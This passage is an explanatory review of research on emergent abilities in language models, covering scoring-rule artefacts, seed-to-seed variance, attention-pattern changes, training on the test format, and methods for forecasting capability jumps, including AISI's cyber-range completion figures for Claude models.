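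This is the best evidence that scoring does not explain the MMLU entries on Wei's list. Scoring could still explain the GSM8K entries, because Du and colleagues scored that benchmark only by exact match. Their curves also bend at a loss of 2.2, below which scores climb gradually rather than leap. Two neighbouring models on either side of the bend would show a jump if they were far enough apart, as the two largest Chinchilla models are. A compiler can't apply the 2.2 figure to another model family, because losses are not directly comparable between families.

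### Making vision models jump

For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps with image models. They chose image models because, to their knowledge, researchers had not seen abrupt changes in what these models could do.

The first were small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then invented a metric that counts an image as reconstructed only if its error is below a fixed cut-off. With suitable cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

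They got similar results with two other designs by giving credit only for a perfect set of answers. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. An older kind of image network had to do the same with handwritten digits. Under such a rule, a network that gets 70% of single digits right would get a set of ten entirely right 3% of the time. That rises to 35% for a network that gets 90% of single digits right, and to 90% for one that gets 99% right.

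The experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring produced any particular jump in a language model. A steady improvement scored under a harsh rule can give the same curve as a sudden improvement scored under a fair one. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, that language models may still have real emergent abilities, and that both explanations could be true of different tasks.

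### Which score matters in use

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open which metric is best, since that depends on what people want from the model. Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* discusses this question using the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, but a coach who wants to know whether she will clear the hurdle needs the second.

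Barak argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially reasoning tasks. A long chain of reasoning may need every step to be right, because one mistake can make the later steps wrong. Exact match then measures what the user needs. He adds that people often can't break a complex task into simpler parts before someone has solved it. In that case they have no smooth score to plot in advance, and even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which tasks the next model will solve.

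The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recently built a test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Because AISI designed the steps, it can report both how many a model completes and whether it completes them all. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports results from this test.

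| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 0 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 (69%) | 3 of 10 runs |

The rate of full completions jumped from zero to 30%, and AISI calls Mythos Preview the first model to solve the test. The average share of steps completed rose less, by 19 percentage points, and the earlier model had already completed about half the steps on average.

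The p-to-the-n model gives a rough estimate of how much the success rate per step improved between the two scores. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. If the success rate per step is s, the expected number of completed steps is s + s² + … + s³². An average of 16 steps implies an s of about 95.3%, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. The failure rate per step would have roughly halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%.

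At those rates, Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%. The observed counts are lower, but with only ten runs they are still compatible with these rates. A model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so the zero for Opus 4.6 may be partly due to the small number of runs.

However, the steps are probably not equally hard. If most runs got stuck at the same difficult step, the average number of steps completed would hardly move until a model got past it, and then both scores could jump together. Something like this may have happened on AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, where Mythos Preview got stuck partway. Both scores also depend on how much text AISI lets a model produce, since the average was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

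A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Someone compiling a list could therefore record 30% or 60% for "Claude Mythos Preview" on The Last Ones, depending on the checkpoint.

The completion rate shows whether a model can carry out the whole attack, but the average number of steps completed is more useful for advance warning, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway when its completion count was still zero.

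### What a compiler should do

1. Keep the models' raw outputs, and the probabilities where developers provide them. Apply every scoring rule to the same outputs, so that a change of prompt or software can't account for the difference.
2. Choose a second rule that gives credit in proportion to what the model got right. For written answers this could be token edit distance, and for long tasks the number of completed steps. For multiple-choice questions, use the probability of the right option as a share of the total for all the options. The loss on the right answer alone is not enough, and BLEU and ROUGE are poor choices because they are sharp themselves.
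3. Set the chance level separately for each rule.
4. Don't record a score of zero as an inability. If a model gets none of n questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 3% for 100 questions. Add questions or draw repeated answers until the limit is low enough to matter, and plot low scores on a logarithmic axis.
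5. If an answer has n tokens or steps, estimate the success rate for one of them and raise it to the power of n. If the result matches the exact-match curve and the single-step rate improves steadily, the scoring rule accounts for the jump. If exact match rises faster than predicted, or the single-step rate bends at the same point, something else is contributing.
6. State in the entry whether the jump appears under both rules, only under the original one, or has not had this check. A jump that appears only under exact match can stay on the list with that label, since complete answers may be what users need. One that appears under both could still be due to chance variation between training runs.

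## Checking whether the jump repeats and whether scale caused it

A jump that still appears under a different scoring rule can still be a fluke of a small test or of one lucky training run. Even a jump that repeats may be due more to the training data than to the size of the model. Most entries are based on one model per size, trained once, so anyone compiling a list needs other evidence to tell whether a jump repeats and whether scale caused it.

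### Small tests and many tasks

Wei and colleagues label the BIG-Bench task "logical args" emergent. They note that it has 32 questions, which may make its curve noisy. If each question has four options, a model that guesses will get 8 right on average, or 25%. The standard error of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 32), about 7.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±15 points. A jump is a difference between two scores, and if both models are guessing, the 95% margin for that difference is about ±21 points.

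Guessing gives 13 or more right answers, a score of at least 41%, in 3.8% of cases. That is a small risk for one task chosen in advance, but Wei and colleagues looked through 210 tasks. If all 210 had 32 questions and every model guessed on all of them, the largest model in a family would score at least 15 percentage points above chance on about eight tasks. In a family of three models, both smaller models would score no more than 5 points above chance (at most 9 right answers) on about four of those eight, and those four would look like jumps. Checking several families gives each task more opportunities to produce a false jump.

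This is a worst case, and the risk falls quickly as the number of questions grows. On 100 questions, guessing reaches 40% less than 0.1% of the time. The expected number of such scores among 210 tasks then falls from eight to about 0.14. Lucky guessing therefore can't explain most of the 67 emergent tasks unless most of them had very few questions. It could explain a few, especially if the people labelling the curves accepted rises of less than 15 points.

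Selection also exaggerates the size of a jump. A task gets onto the list because some model scored well on it, and part of a high score on a short test is usually luck, so the model would tend to score lower on new questions of the same kind. The best check is to write more questions. It also helps if a second model scores above chance, since two independent guessers would both reach 41% on a 32-question test only about once in 700 tries. Entries in which only a family's largest model beats chance lack this support.

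### Training the same model again

Adding more test questions can't remove the randomness in training. Before training starts, a program fills the model's parameters with random numbers and shuffles the training text. A number called the random seed determines both the starting parameters and the order of the text. Two runs with different seeds produce different models, even if the design, data and size are the same.

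Zhao and colleagues studied how much this matters by training small Transformers hundreds of times. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, and the input contained hints that marked matching digits, because earlier work had found that this helps Transformers handle numbers longer than those they were trained on. They varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer (explained below) and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers, using 200 seeds at each size.

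At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of runs that got more than 20% of the answers right mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

A made-up example shows how gradually improving odds can produce a jump. Suppose a failed run scores 0% and a successful run scores 80%.

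| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Third | 55% | 44% | 80% |
| Largest | 80% | 64% | 80% |

A developer who trains one model of each size has a 62% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 80%. The jump is most likely to come at the third size (28%), followed by the largest (23%) and the second (12%). There is a 31% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. In the remaining 7% of cases, all four models fail or all four succeed. Two developers using the same recipe could therefore report that the same ability appears at different sizes, even if both measured correctly.

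Zhao and colleagues found real thresholds, but at smaller sizes than a single series of runs would suggest. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer. In another experiment, models trained to count over short ranges were tested on longer ones. Models with one layer never succeeded on the longer ranges, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Scale can thus make an ability possible at one size but likely only at a larger one, and a list entry based on single runs doesn't reliably identify either size.

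The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over the test. The clusters were therefore not just a product of exact-match scoring, although on this measure, as with exact match, a single bad mistake is enough to give an answer a poor score.

The counting experiment, with 250 seeds per size, also produced a U-shaped curve, with average accuracy falling and then rising as the models got wider. Among the runs that got at least half the answers right, however, average accuracy rose throughout. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that reached that threshold. Some of the U-shaped curves from the Inverse Scaling Prize might have the same cause, but checking this directly would require training models as large as PaLM many times.

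### The same test with language

Addition and counting are artificial tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also trained models on simple English sentences. The models had to turn a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"). A model could also learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both, so only the test could show which rule a model had learned.

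With 80 seeds per size, most three-layer models scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The six-layer models did better on average, but their scores varied more from seed to seed. Someone who trained only one could have concluded either that depth solves the problem or that depth makes it worse.

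For MMLU, training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with different random numbers to simulate separate training runs.

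When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The larger model's runs consistently reached that level already at 10%. The number of these runs is unclear, because the main text gives 80 for each mixture and an appendix gives 20. The smaller model's clusters were also visible in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

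This experiment is weaker evidence about Wei's MMLU entries than the number of runs suggests. All the runs started from the same pretrained model, so they differ less than models trained from scratch would. The runs in the low cluster also failed differently from the models on the list. They scored near 0% on a four-option test, which means they didn't give valid answers at all, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored about 25%, as if it were guessing among the options. The experiment shows that luck can determine whether a model learns the format of a test, but it doesn't show that luck produced Chinchilla's jump.

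### Scores that hardly depend on the seed

On ordinary benchmarks, separate runs can be much more alike. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models from the open Pythia family at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there were ten seeds for each size. Each was a complete training run on about 300 billion tokens of natural language. Larger models consistently did better on four of the eight benchmarks, and no model beat chance on the other four.

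On the other four tests, scores were generally consistent across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size and found two out of 50. Both had 410 million parameters and had spikes in training loss. But this search would miss the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe. If five runs scored 0% and five scored 80%, each would be only about one standard deviation from the average, so none would count as an outlier. The closeness of the scores at each size is better evidence against clusters on these tests.

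The models agreed less on individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On the tests they describe in detail, agreement between seeds settled at around 0.5, so models with nearly equal scores got different questions right. The average score on a broad benchmark can be stable even if a single ability depends on the seed, and lists of jumps usually consist of narrower tasks.

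The number of training runs a compiler needs depends on the claim. If ten training runs at one model size, each with a different seed, all fail, the chance that a run succeeds could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), so ten failures don't establish that a model of that size can't learn the task. Nobody is likely to train a model the size of PaLM 540B ten times, but a compiler can at least count the training runs behind an entry and avoid describing a single failure as a limit of that size.

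### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. In one task, the model sees the digits 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present once 9 was the model's most probable next token.

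All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two saved checkpoints, so the jump was not just an effect of scoring only the most probable token.

The jump coincided with new attention patterns. Attention heads in a Transformer control how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy, and the model needed both heads to continue the sequence.

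To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. They first did this one head at a time, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the improvement. They got similar results on three other tasks, including one where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Choosing heads by their effect on a prompt probably exaggerates the result for that prompt. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than the patterns and the jump appearing at the same time, because the ability appeared when one part of the model was changed.

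An artificial task suggests why such learning is abrupt. The model is given 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and knowing two of the three doesn't help predict the answer. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, each time the model learned which bits determined one of the outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost instantly.

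Scale helped in these experiments, and the number of attention heads mattered more than the size of each head once the heads were big enough. A larger model may have more chances to learn a useful pattern, which would fit the finding that success becomes more likely with size rather than appearing at a fixed size. This explanation is still a conjecture for most entries on the lists, because the largest Pythia model in the study has about 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3 175B.

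These results are compatible with the stable averages of van der Wal and colleagues. If each question depends on a different pattern, and each run learns the patterns in a different order, the average over hundreds of questions will rise smoothly in every run. A benchmark score would jump only if many of the questions depended on the same pattern. However, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, an analysis of five training runs, reports that the loss on individual tokens often rises or falls suddenly, and that these changes are surprisingly consistent from run to run.

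### Abilities that disappear and return

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found cases where an ability appeared during training but didn't last, which a compiler who tests only finished models might miss. They used OLMo3, whose developers have released all its training data and intermediate checkpoints, and tested the checkpoints on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the worked examples are arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of the correct 8.

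The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training compute grew by less than 1% between successive checkpoints. On another test, the model had to identify a historical figure from about a hundred scattered facts and then answer further questions about him. When the figure was Hitler, it usually named him correctly, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

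Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations:

- The model's scores on ten common datasets were stable over the same period, so its performance was not fluctuating in general.
- The swings remained when they measured the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so a scoring threshold was not the cause.
- One extra training step changed the probabilities very little, even with a high learning rate, so the swings did not come from single steps.
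- Averaging the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

They suggest that simple habits, such as continuing a sequence, compete inside the model with more general methods, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. They haven't shown this directly for the swing from 81% to 0%. Scale did make a difference, since the 7-billion-parameter version stayed near zero throughout training on some tasks that the larger one could often do. But the larger model had similar swings on harder tasks.

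Wen and colleagues designed their questions to set two ways of answering against each other, so their result doesn't mean that a typical benchmark score could suddenly collapse. The result matters most for entries such as TruthfulQA, where a common misconception competes with the right answer, and for inverse-scaling tasks such as Hindsight Neglect, where the examples contain an accidental pattern. For these, a compiler should test several late checkpoints if the developer has published them. This takes far less compute than training the model again, though it can't show what another seed would have produced.

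### When a smaller model has the ability

A jump that repeats may still have a cause other than scale. The best-known evidence in the 2022 paper is a set of 14 BIG-Bench tasks that PaLM 62B could do but the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B could not. PaLM 62B also used 8% less training compute than GPT-3 175B and 48% less than LaMDA 137B. The tasks include cryptic crosswords, logic puzzles, anachronisms, metaphors and questions in Persian.

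Wei and colleagues suggest several reasons. PaLM's training data contained more text in other languages and more computer code than LaMDA's, and PaLM splits numbers into single digits. PaLM 62B was also trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 13 per parameter, compared with about 5 for LaMDA 137B and fewer than 2 for GPT-3 175B. Wei and colleagues could not say which difference mattered because nobody had trained models that changed them one at a time, which they thought would be too expensive.

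Scale may still have mattered for the 14 tasks. PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B were trained on the same number of tokens with the same recipe, and only the larger one could do these tasks. If retraining with another random seed would give the same difference, size mattered within the PaLM family. The comparison with GPT-3 and LaMDA shows that size alone was not enough. For the Persian questions, Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters.

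Changing the training data can produce a jump even when model size stays fixed. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned a grammatical rule only once certain words were frequent enough in the training text. In the question-formation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80% when sentences that favour the correct rule, like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, made up 10% of one part of the training data. The curve of accuracy against the share of these sentences looks like that of a typical emergent ability.

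Instruction following shows how quickly a listed size can become outdated. The entry still gives 68 billion parameters, but an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 soon showed similar behaviour. T5 has a separate component for reading the input, and models with one usually benefit more from instruction finetuning. OpenAI then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with human feedback, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models.

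The three results show that following instructions doesn't require a model with tens of billions of parameters. But they used different designs, training methods and tests, so the drop from 68 billion to 1.3 billion parameters doesn't show that the model size needed for one fixed ability fell by a factor of about 52. Finding an ability in a large model can lead to smaller models that have it, because researchers then know what to train for.

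### Practice with the format of MMLU

Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how much this affects benchmark scores and reported jumps. The paper distinguishes this practice from cheating, where a model has an unfair advantage because it has seen the actual test questions. Developers may legitimately train on other multiple-choice questions, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

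They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems. All were base models, which means that their developers had not reported finetuning them to follow instructions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split them into models trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports from around then began to mention training practices of this kind. To compare the groups at equal compute, they fitted this formula:

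A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. For older models, predicted accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches c, then rises by the same amount with each further doubling of compute. θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. If newer models were better because they had already been trained on the task, the extra training should help older models more and close the gap. As a check, the researchers also created a gap deliberately by training only some copies of the older models on the task, then tried to close it by giving all the copies the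 same extra training.

| Advantage in percentage points | MMLU before extra practice | MMLU after | GSM8K before extra practice | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Both the natural gap and the artificial one almost disappeared, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This supports the explanation that newer models did better mostly because they had more practice.

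Another experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage comes from the question format. ARC and HellaSwag also have four options per question, but the usual method doesn't show the model a list of them. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with a list of options, as MMLU does, newer models were ahead by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised test questions would not easily explain a gap that depends on how the options are presented.

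Scores also rose more gradually with compute the more the models were trained on the task. On MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that accuracy started to climb at a much smaller scale. The formula fitted better too, explaining 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores after the extra training, up from 94.3%. Many small models that had scored at chance evidently had enough knowledge to do better but could not use it in a multiple-choice test.

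This explanation is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. The MMLU practice questions came from other benchmarks and totalled about 30 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pre-training and unlikely to teach the contents of 57 subjects. The maths practice was about 200 million tokens of worked problems, which could teach a model a good deal of maths as well as how to present an answer. A smoother GSM8K curve therefore doesn't prove that the small models could already do the maths.

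Trouble with the multiple-choice format may also explain why Du and colleagues saw MMLU scores stay at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, even with continuous metrics. A model that can't yet connect what it has learned to the lettered options will give the right letter no more probability than the others, whatever the scoring rule. Their models could have learned the format when they reached that loss. The Qwen experiment also fits, since luck determined which models learned to give valid answers. DeepMind has not released the Chinchilla models behind the 51 MMLU entries, and nobody has tested this explanation on them.

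Those entries are still correct as records of few-shot prompting, because the smaller Chinchilla model failed when it got only a handful of examples. But they are poor evidence that a model needs 70 billion parameters to know anything useful about the subjects. To separate the two claims, someone compiling a list could train each model in a family on the same questions from other tests, then record the smallest model size that beats chance with that training and the smallest that does so without it.

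## Testing whether listed jumps could have been forecast

A jump may have been foreseeable even if it repeats, appears under different scoring rules and is caused by increased scale. To test this, a forecaster must predict the scale at which scores will start to rise, using only models that still score at about chance.

Explaining a jump afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. The p-to-the-n model fits many exact-match curves, but only if you already know how accuracy on single tokens grew. Wei and colleagues saw LaMDA's loss improve before its scores did, but they say this does not let them predict where the jump will come.

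Forecasting is also easier once small models begin to succeed at a task, because their scores form a trend that can be extended. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities this way, across a thousandfold gap in compute. No comparable result exists for tasks on which every available model scores at chance level.

### Finetuning small models to find the threshold

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt. It tested many checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA models, at sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With few-shot prompting, scores stayed at chance until pre-training loss fell to a certain level, then climbed. After finetuning on the task, scores followed the same pattern but began to climb at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. More finetuning data increased this shift. The shift was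 the same for models of different sizes if their losses matched.

They describe the curve with this formula:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score before the rise, and A is how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. E is the loss at which the rise begins, and forecasting the jump means estimating it. For example, if B is 25%, A is 100 points per unit of loss and E is 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%.

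The second formula says how E depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting both formulas together to the results of many finetuning runs. The forecaster then sets D to the number of worked examples in the few-shot prompt, as if the prompt were a tiny finetuning set. With the made-up values k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.8, the rise begins at a loss of 2.15 after finetuning on 1,000 examples and at 2.03 after finetuning on 100. For a five-example prompt, the formula gives 1.88. Someone whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe where the first two rises begin and forecast where the third will.

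Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to find where the few-shot rise actually began. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld more and more of the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still work.

| Test | What it asks for | Lead in compute | Lead in doublings |
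|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 0.9 |

The lead is how much more training compute the first model above chance used than the most heavily trained model the forecaster needed. On MMLU, the first model above chance used about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, and checkpoints trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs were enough for a good forecast.

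These figures are somewhat generous. The GSM8K lead is measured from the earliest successful forecast, even though a later one using slightly more data narrowly missed. Three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had also passed the bend on GSM8K, with scores under 3%, but the forecast still worked when they were excluded.

The tolerance is a bigger problem. In a separate calculation for LLaMA 2, Snell and colleagues estimate that lowering the loss by about 0.15 is equivalent to growing the model from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. By simple proportion, a fall of 0.1 would correspond to a model nearly three times as large. The conversion will differ for OpenLLaMA, but an allowed error of roughly that size is larger than the leads on CoLA and CommonsenseQA. A forecaster who always predicted that a jump was about to happen might have passed those two tests. The MMLU and GSM8K results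 are more convincing, and several forecasts came much closer than the tolerance required.

The test was also not blind, because the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared versions of their formula on the same four tasks. The version with the logarithm generally did best, but it would have to be tried on new tasks to show that it was more than a good fit to these four.

In the Chinchilla, GPT-3 and PaLM families on Wei's list, the largest model used 9 to 66 times as much compute as the next largest. The method's 4.3-fold lead in compute covers only the first part of such a gap. DeepMind could perhaps have located Chinchilla's MMLU threshold in advance if it lay just above the 7.1-billion-parameter model, but the method would probably have failed if the threshold lay near 70 billion parameters. The method also requires training data for the task and permission to finetune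 the model, and outsiders did not have that permission for Chinchilla or PaLM.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the outcome. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, LLaMA 2 solved 0.04% at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. After finetuning all three models, they forecast that few-shot scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The forecast is a good example to follow because it specifies a task, a model family, a size and a margin of error. They had no larger LLaMA 2 to check it against. Testing a newer family trained on more code would not show whether the forecast was right, because it assumes the same training data.

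Snell and colleagues leave open why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model that more pre-training would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. On MMLU, the second explanation fits the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that practice with multiple-choice questions lets much smaller models beat chance. Snell and colleagues also doubt that finetuning on one task would work as well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

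### Opposite trends that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while scores on some of the questions change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty and plotted each group separately. They used 56 open models from many families and six multiple-choice tests on which scores jump, including MMLU and a BIG-Bench test in Persian.

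Each question's score is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the right option, as a share of the total it gives all the options. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (perfect). On a four-option question, a model that gives every option the same probability scores −0.56. A question counts as easy if models below the threshold had a good average score on it.

As compute increased, performance on the easy questions rose, fell, then rose again and kept rising, while performance on the hard questions fell and then rose. Before the jump, the two trends roughly offset each other, so the overall score barely changed. The jump began at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to rise again.

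Two MMLU questions from Wu and Lo's appendix show the cancelling on a small scale. One asks which of four foods comes from cacao seeds (chocolate). The other asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface (none of the listed options). The three models belong to the Pythia family, and the scores below follow from the probabilities Wu and Lo report.

| Model | Probability of "chocolate" | Score | Probability of "none" | Score | Average score |
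|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 37% | −0.40 | 11% | −0.79 | −0.59 |
| 160 million | 71% | −0.08 | 2% | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| 1 billion | 32% | −0.46 | 18% | −0.67 | −0.57 |

The scores on individual questions vary widely, while the average stays between −0.52 and −0.59. The largest of the three models assigned soy sauce as high a probability as chocolate.

Wu and Lo explain the results on the easy questions by double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error falls, rises, then falls again as the network grows. They explain the results on the hard questions by a distracting easier task, an idea from work on inverse scaling. One hard question asks where heat doesn't flow, and small models favoured the answer that would be right without the "doesn't".

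Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. In the table, the 160-million-parameter model puts most of its probability on a few answers, while the billion-parameter model spreads it almost evenly. If the smaller models choose their favoured answers at random, the questions they happen to get right would count as easy and the ones they get wrong as hard. A larger model that spreads its probability more evenly would bring scores on both groups back towards −0.56, so one curve would bend down and the other up without any model having learned anything. Wu and Lo found no opposing trends on three tests where scores improve steadily, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the models were not guessing on those tests to begin with. It would be better to sort the questions using one set of models and plot the results of another.

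Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has five steps:

1. Keep only the models below the threshold and divide the questions into easy, medium and hard.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, and extend both beyond the threshold.
3. Average the two curves.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, using the relation between the two scores in the smaller models.
5. Shift the curve so that its average accuracy on the smaller models is right.

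On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On BIG-Bench arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration.

However, the method uses information that a real forecaster would lack. Wu and Lo located the threshold (about 3 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU) by looking at the whole accuracy curve, including the part they then forecast. They also chose a quadratic for the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy ones because they had seen the shapes of the two trends. A quadratic that falls and then turns must keep rising, so choosing that curve largely determines the forecast. Fourth- and sixth-degree curves for the hard questions forecast poorly, as did a seventh-degree curve for the easy ones. When they lowered the MMLU cut-off to about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the fifth-degree curve failed too, although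 a third-degree one still captured the trend.

The result suggests that models scoring at chance can contain usable information about how later models will perform. It doesn't show that someone in 2021 could have forecast the MMLU jump, because nobody knew then which curves to fit.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

The wrong answer options are a large part of the difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks through each stage of scoring, in five model families, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Schaeffer had also led the 2023 paper that called many jumps a mirage.

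The tester takes the probability that the model assigns to the text of the right option, out of everything it could write. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right option's share. The answer counts as correct if that share is larger than any other option's.

The correlation with compute weakens at each stage. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share had a correlation that high for only about 40%, and the correlations for accuracy were weaker still. Other benchmarks showed a similar decline.

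Suppose the right option has a share of 40% on a four-option question. The model is correct if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 60%, so a forecaster who knew only the 40% could not tell whether the model would answer correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these effects don't average out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

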